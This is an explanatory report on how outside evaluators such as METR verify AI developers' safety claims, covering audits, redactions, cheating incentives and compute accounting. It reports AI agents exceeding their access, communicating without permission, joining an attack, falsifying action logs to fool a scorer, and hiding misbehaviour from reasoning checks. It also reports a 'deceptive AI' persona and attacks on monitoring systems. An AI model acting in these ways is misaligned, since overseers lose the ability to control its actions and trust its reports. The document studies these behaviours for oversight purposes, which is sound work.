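Records can also show how the developer graded a model's answers during training. If the grader penalises reasoning text that mentions misbehaviour, the model may learn to stop mentioning it and carry on misbehaving. The reasoning would then mislead a verifier who later reads it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic first said that Claude Opus 4 had faced negligible pressure from such grading. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the disclosures in the August 2026 Risk Report included considerable grading pressure on models' reasoning and a production run that trained a model directly on misbehaviour.

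The records also include abandoned results, such as test scores for versions that a developer never published. In the 2025 review, METR asked about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early checkpoints of Opus 4, and Anthropic shared evidence about the persona and the steps the company had taken to remove it.

Finally, a verifier can check whether a company has done what it says it does. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off. Someone testing the public service could have found the filters working throughout.

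Asking for records can lead a developer to find problems it had missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and had found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR then noticed a set that the search had left out, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

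### How to question a developer

METR's 2025 review is a useful model because it describes its procedure in detail:

1. METR read the full report alongside the version that Anthropic planned to publish, as well as a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams.
2. It wrote down the assumptions that its conclusion would depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one with a short explanation.
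3. It asked for further evidence on the answers that mattered most.
4. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare the two accounts.

The list of assumptions, which METR calls an assurance checklist, covered matters that no test of the finished model could settle. For example, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken a dangerous ability, and that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training. In the last items, METR asked whether Anthropic had withheld anything a researcher would consider essential. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which gives anyone who knows an answer is false a chance to object.

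A company can still lie on a checklist, but a specific written answer is easier to refute than an omission. An honest company may also discover that it was wrong, as Anthropic did about the training pressure.

The interviews were the weakest part. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR had spoken to only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation it had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models. The conclusion therefore depended heavily on Anthropic's good faith.

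Suppose one employee in 20 knows about a problem and would mention it if asked. An interview with one randomly chosen employee has a 95% chance of missing it. Fifteen interviews, about as many as METR held for its longest study of Anthropic, would still miss it almost half the time:

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%

Bringing the chance of a miss below 5% would take 59 interviews. A verifier can manage with far fewer by choosing people by their role, such as the engineers who wrote the grader or ran the tests. That requires a list of who did what and the right to contact those people without going through their managers. In the 2025 review, METR was allowed to contact employees privately.

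### Five engagements compared

In a review of a company's records, the developer writes the argument and the verifier looks for flaws in it. In an assessment or an investigation, the verifier gathers evidence and reaches its own conclusion. This takes longer but makes it harder for the developer to steer the result by choosing the topics.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would operate outside the companies' control. METR tested internal models and could read their reasoning. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

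Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on a single document, the internal version of the August report, and call the review relatively lightweight. The longest engagement produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October.

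| Subject and date of publication | What METR could use | Time | Developer's control over the text | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, other internal documents, written answers, one interview on the checklist | About ten weeks | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication and changed nothing | The risk of catastrophic sabotage was low |
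| Four companies, May 2026 | Internal models with their reasoning, non-public evidence | One month | Each company approved the non-public evidence | On hard tasks, agents often broke rules and acted deceptively |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, nine researchers | Six days on site | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms | About 1,200 agents communicated without permission, and about 700 joined the attack |
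| Anthropic's Risk Report, 20 October 2026 | The internal report only | Not stated | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither | The risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| Anthropic's research, 5 November 2026 | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | Models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks |

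More access did not mean more public evidence. The eleven-week engagement has the heaviest redactions in the table, while Anthropic cut nothing from the review based on one document. Even in the longest engagement, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Deeper access helped METR question Anthropic's conclusions. During the eleven weeks, METR also examined the part of the Risk Report about AI that automates research, a danger for which Anthropic has an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

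### When the agents write the records

In the Hugging Face case, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged them. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. That left out the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's systems that continued after 13 July.

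At first OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps in this set, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They already had some of these transcripts.

To find out how complete this set was, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. It estimated that agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. A verifier can use the same check wherever two records cover the same events, because a developer that hides a transcript would also have to remove every trace of it from the other record. But the sample was small enough that, by the rule of three,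 even if METR had traced all 100 messages, up to 3% of the roughly 63,000 on the board, or about 1,900, could have come from agents outside the set.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of them, the agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions to mislead an automated scorer that they expected to read it. METR saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive human investigators.

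All the falsified entries METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. But METR searched for them with an AI classifier that missed some known cases, so the true share of falsified entries is probably higher. More skilful falsification would also be harder to notice. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the board in any important way, but could not rule it out.

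In an ordinary audit, the auditor checks whether the company has altered its records. When the records describe what AI agents did, the verifier also has to check whether the agents could have altered them. A commitment or a hash chain would reveal later changes, but not an entry that was false from the start. The recording software therefore has to run where the agents cannot reach it and send each entry straight to storage they cannot edit. The verifier could also compare the entries with an independent record, such as the network traffic.

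METR's *Updates* summarises a later METR article arguing that developers should treat the tools for observing agents as security-critical. It also lists two exercises, published in March and October 2026, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

METR's reading of the records had a similar problem. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may have made its conduct look more innocent. METR noticed no deliberate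 lies but doubts that it would have detected them. It would be sensible to have another developer's model repeat part of the analysis.

### What redaction leaves the public to take on trust

Developers have legitimate reasons to redact information. A full account of how a company trains its models would help its competitors, and details of its safeguards could help attackers. But readers cannot tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient for the developer unless someone they trust has seen both the redacted and unredacted versions.

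In 2025, METR reviewed the redactions in the pilot report. Anthropic gave it the complete and redacted versions and asked it to comment publicly on the differences. METR considered what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the public lost more than the company gained, and whether any of the missing material affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small, justified and clearly marked. Readers still had to trust METR, but they knew what it had checked.

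Readers must take much more of the November 2026 assessment on trust. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions targeted confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

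Readers can still see METR's analysis of benchmark scores, in which METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR also guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but the public has much less information for judging that figure.

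METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same files, but outsiders cannot find out whether one would. METR's terms let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. These disclosures keep readers from mistaking a heavily redacted report for a complete one, but do not help them check it.

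Even a true public statement can mislead when it omits details. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A reader could easily have taken that to mean a factor of 1.3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

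Similarly, in the October review, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public Risk Report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A developer could reduce the need for trust by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the unredacted report, so that a regulator or court could later confirm which version the evaluator had read.

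### Independence, staff and authority

In September 2026 the commentator Gyges criticised METR as lacking the independence, staff and authority for this kind of work. METR's published terms answer part of the criticism about independence. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the August investigation or from Anthropic for the November assessment, and it reports raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It has also publicly criticised the companies it examines. In May 2026 it found that an Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low (METR, 2026).

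METR depends on the companies for access, though, and says this affects its work. During the August investigation, it knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledges that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. It also accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. In the November assessment, one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. More such cases will arise because the field is small and evaluators and developers recruit the same people.

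The criticism about staffing is harder to answer. Three people cannot read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so METR had to rely on AI agents it did not fully trust. More money will help, but only if there are enough qualified people to hire.

METR has no legal authority. In the Hugging Face case, it could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems itself. At Anthropic, it planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, and METR could only report the decision.

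Anthropic's proposed remedy is to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access close to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders should see the sensitive material and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. It adds that evaluators should have the necessary expertise, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Embedded evaluators have more time to learn which records exist and whom to ask, whereas an evaluator who visits for two days has to rely on the developer to choose the files, as METR first did at OpenAI.

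Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on these terms, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, an improvement on the October review. It can require redactions only within categories defined in advance, but it decides what falls into them. An outside arbitrator could settle such disputes more credibly.

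Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. But a bank examiner represents a regulator that can demand documents and penalise the bank, while METR has access only because Anthropic chose to grant it. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, warned that access alone does not make an evaluation credible. She said that evaluators need the right expertise and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

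### Who has to be audited

Six leading developers voluntarily pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Anthropic describes this as a pledge to partner with independent "auditors or evaluators", and names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its own.

The deadline is for hiring an auditor, so a company could meet it by signing a contract before anyone has inspected its records. The pledge also does not settle how rigorous an audit must be, and it is still unclear who should pay evaluators and guarantee their access. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

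Illinois law requires yearly audits, so a developer there cannot simply decline one the way it could under a voluntary pledge. But the duty to hire an auditor does not by itself give the auditor a regulator's powers.

The EU relies more on its own officials. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, but does not require a yearly outside audit. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. If a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model and its source code. Unlike METR, it can fine a developer that refuses access.

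## How cheating moves to whatever is not checked

The threat of a fine or a failed audit gives a developer a reason to do well on whatever the auditor examines. It may also give the developer a reason to neglect the rest, or to move any cheating there. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem in employment contracts, where a worker has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them.

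### Rewarding only what can be measured

One example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expect this to make teachers spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some teachers may also cheat. In 1989 a South Carolina school caught a teacher giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

A developer's safety team might face a similar choice between working on an auditor's published safety test and looking for dangerous failures that the test does not cover. The auditor sees the score but not how hard the team looked for other failures. Suppose the team will work ten weeks even without a bonus, and the value of its work is the weeks spent on one task multiplied by the weeks spent on the other, so the work is worthless if the team skips either task.

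| | Weeks on the test | Weeks on other failures | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Bonus for the test score | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Without a bonus, the team has no reason to prefer either task, so it divides its time as its managers ask. With a bonus, every week it moves to the test raises its pay, and it even works two extra weeks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in cases like this. The bonus also makes the score less informative, because a team with a high score has no longer looked for other failures.

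Neglecting the unmeasured task usually does less damage than this, so some reward may be worthwhile. If the employer can measure one task exactly and the worker does some of both, the best reward for an extra hour on the measured task is

value of that hour − (value of an hour on the other task × hours lost from the other task)

Suppose an extra hour on the measured task is worth $100 and an hour on the other task $150. If the extra hour takes 0.4 hours from the other task, the best reward is $100 − $60 = $40. If it takes 0.8 hours, the result is −$20, so the employer should pay nothing. But if work on the measured task makes the other task easier and adds 0.2 hours to it, the best reward rises to $130. Some checks probably help in this way. For example, a developer that keeps a complete training log for an auditor can also use it to find its own mistakes.

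The argument for not rewarding the measured task also fails when honest work is the easiest way to pass the check. A provider that has to prove which model wrote a random sample of its replies will find it easier to run the right model than to break the cryptography. Proof-of-Learning was meant to work this way, but attackers forged its logs with less work than training takes. Training a model on published test questions is even easier than forging those logs.

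Sometimes a verifier can restrict an activity that it cannot measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but a very slow one to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently join a training run spread over many such groups.

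### When cheating pays

A developer that cares only about money will cheat if the gain is greater than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Naci Cankaya takes this rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. To deter cheating, the penalty therefore has to exceed

gain ÷ chance of detection

The table gives the penalty needed to deter a fraud worth $1 million.

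| Chance of detection | If the cheat keeps the gain when caught | If the cheat also loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | $99 million |
| 10% | $10 million | $9 million |
| 50% | $2 million | $1 million |
| 95% | $1.05 million | $53,000 |

The penalty can include lost customers as well as fines. But a company cannot lose more than it has, so if the check catches only 1% of cheats, no fine will deter a small developer.

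False alarms raise the necessary penalty, because an honest developer may have to pay it too. Cheating then stops paying only when

(chance of detection − chance of a false alarm) × penalty > gain

If a check catches 1% of cheats and wrongly accuses 0.5% of honest developers, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to deter cheating, and each check costs an honest developer $1 million on average. If it catches 95% and wrongly accuses 1%, the penalty has to exceed about $1.06 million, and the average cost to an honest developer is about $11,000.

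Investigating each alarm before punishing anyone reduces the harm to honest developers, but it lets cheaters blame a technical fault. Cankaya proposes that both sides first measure how often the system produces errors by itself. They would also agree on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that must end by finding either technical error or deliberate cheating.

### Combining checks

Three checks that catch 60%, 50% and 40% of cheats miss 40%, 50% and 60%. If their errors are independent, the chance that a cheat escapes all three is

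0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12%

so together they catch 88%. But if all three rely on the same training log, a developer that can forge the log defeats them all. If half of the cheats can do this, the three checks catch only 44%, fewer than the best of them would catch alone if it used evidence that nobody could forge. False alarms add up too. If each check wrongly accuses 1% of honest developers, about 3% will fail at least one.

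Cankaya's design analyses the evidence on at least three separate computer systems. The developer trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The systems come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible, so one flaw is unlikely to affect them all. They release a result only if they agree.

A strong check on one part of a claim does not make up for a weak check on another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rational cheat will choose whichever route carries the lowest risk. If a verifier would catch 95% of substituted models, 95% of altered logs and 10% of hidden training runs, the cheat will hide a training run. Raising the first two figures to 99% would not make the cheat any more likely to be caught. A cheat might also split a large violation into pieces small enough to escape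 each check.

### Training on undeclared chips

Hidden training runs are often the least checked way to cheat, because a verifier can replay only the runs that the developer has recorded. To rule out unrecorded runs, the verifier has to account for the developer's chips and the hours they ran. In the scheme Scher and Thiergart describe for a data centre, the operator would keep a register of what its chips did, the verifier would re-run part of the declared work, and the operator would then show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

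Electricity meters can show how long the chips were active, but the verifier also has to judge how long the declared work should have taken. DeepSeek-V3 is a useful example, because its developer declared 2.664 million chip-hours for about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly a third of the chips' peak speed. If the chips could have run at half their peak, the same work would have needed only

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (990 trillion × 0.5 × 3,600) ≈ 1.85 million chip-hours

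That would leave about 800,000 chip-hours, enough for a hidden run nearly half as large as the declared one. But if DeepSeek could reach only a third of peak speed, a verifier who assumed a half would wrongly treat 30% of its chip-hours as suspicious. Baker and colleagues report that the share of peak speed achieved can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They suggest that verifiers could help developers reach the assumed efficiency.

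A verifier could also estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, or check whether the pattern of power use fits the declared work. Neither method is reliable yet. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so they perform more operations than the declared work seems to need. A cheater might do the declared work in fewer hours while imitating its usual power pattern.

Meters cannot help with chips whose location the verifier does not know. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have a known owner. They expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but about a million would remain unaccounted for.

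Satellites can usually spot a data centre with the power of at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If an owner tries to hide a site, investigators cannot rule out its existence even if it has 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At the speed DeepSeek reported, 10,000 chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in 11 days, and 1,000 could do it in under four months. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one proposed treaty would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s, far below what satellites can detect.

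*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easily an undersea data centre could be detected. But Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build one, so their employees could reveal the project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise recommends interviewing data-centre operators, air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors. Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips from the factory, because the supply chain is narrow and developers may be able to spread a training run over many small sites.

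These proposals are meant for treaties, where a government might help its companies cheat. An auditor of a single company can usually compare the company's records with those of its chip suppliers, cloud providers and electricity company. The auditor should ask about foreign providers too, since the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers can rent computers in other jurisdictions to avoid checks.

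### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways for states to check each other's large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of chips for several months. In principle, each could detect false declarations, forbidden work and hidden computers.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Some features exist, but attackers can probably defeat them | A state cannot break into the chips it owns |
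| Network taps | Separate devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | The verifier can read the data and match it to the declared work |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show how much the chips worked, and the verifier re-runs samples | Needs new tests and secure computers for the re-runs | A cheat cannot imitate the expected measurements |
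| Whistleblower programmes | Staff meet the verifier privately and regularly | Usable soon | Enough people know about the cheating, and one will report it |
| Staff interviews | The verifier looks for inconsistent answers | Usable soon | Staff cannot all lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | In use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings | Agencies can find the evidence |

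The most disputed assumption is that chips can be secure against the state that owns them. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Cankaya recommends that rival states each use their own simple devices and compare results, rather than try to build advanced chips that both would trust. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board gave estimates for hardware-based checks between states that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

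Verification layers that depend on staff work best when many people know about a project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people may know enough to expose a violation. A government could also restrict a secret project to a small group of loyal employees.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on the computations inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate already assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

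### A verification plan for one statement

A developer's claim that it serves the tested model and trained it only on the declared data depends on five links. A developer who wants to cheat needs to break only one of them.

| Link | Check | Access needed | Remaining way to cheat | Sign of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor tested this file of weights | A commitment to the weights before the test, and an attestation that the test used them | White-box access in a sealed environment | Serve the same weights with different filters or instructions | Ordinary accounts get noticeably different answers from the auditor's |
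| Customers get the same file | Proofs or Token-DiFR for a random sample of replies | The proofs, or the weights, settings, seeds and replies | Leave a substitute's replies out of the log | A customer has a reply that is missing from the log |
| The declared training produced this file | Signed records of every step from the random starting weights, and replay of random steps | Checkpoints, data, code and logs | Put all the undeclared text into one or two steps | An unusually large change in the weights, or an abandoned run |
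| The list covers all the data | A commitment to the list before training, a comparison with every batch, and tests for planted strings | Records, and token probabilities for the strings | List text written by another model without revealing what that model was trained on | Text with no named source, or traces of another model's watermark |
| No undeclared training contributed | Counts of chips and chip-hours, invoices and staff interviews | Meters, purchase and cloud records, and staff | Use hidden chips, or rent some through another company | Unexplained payments, power use or chip-hours |

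The developer has to commit to its data before training, to its weights before the test, and to its replies and training records before the verifier chooses a sample.

The checks also differ in strength. If a provider replaces 5% of its replies, 60 proofs have a 95% chance of exposing it, so a penalty just above $1.05 million would deter a fraud worth $1 million. Replaying 1% of training steps has only a 1% chance of catching a single bad step, so the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to deter a fraud of the same value. The verifier should therefore replay the steps that changed the weights most as well as the random ones.

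If the records of every training step are genuine, a hidden training run can influence the model only indirectly, for example by producing some of the declared training text, but if the developer can forge those records, the hidden run may have produced the model. The search for undeclared chips therefore has to use evidence the developer does not control, such as its suppliers' invoices. Without that evidence, the verifier can report that the training records match the declared data, but not that the developer used no other data.
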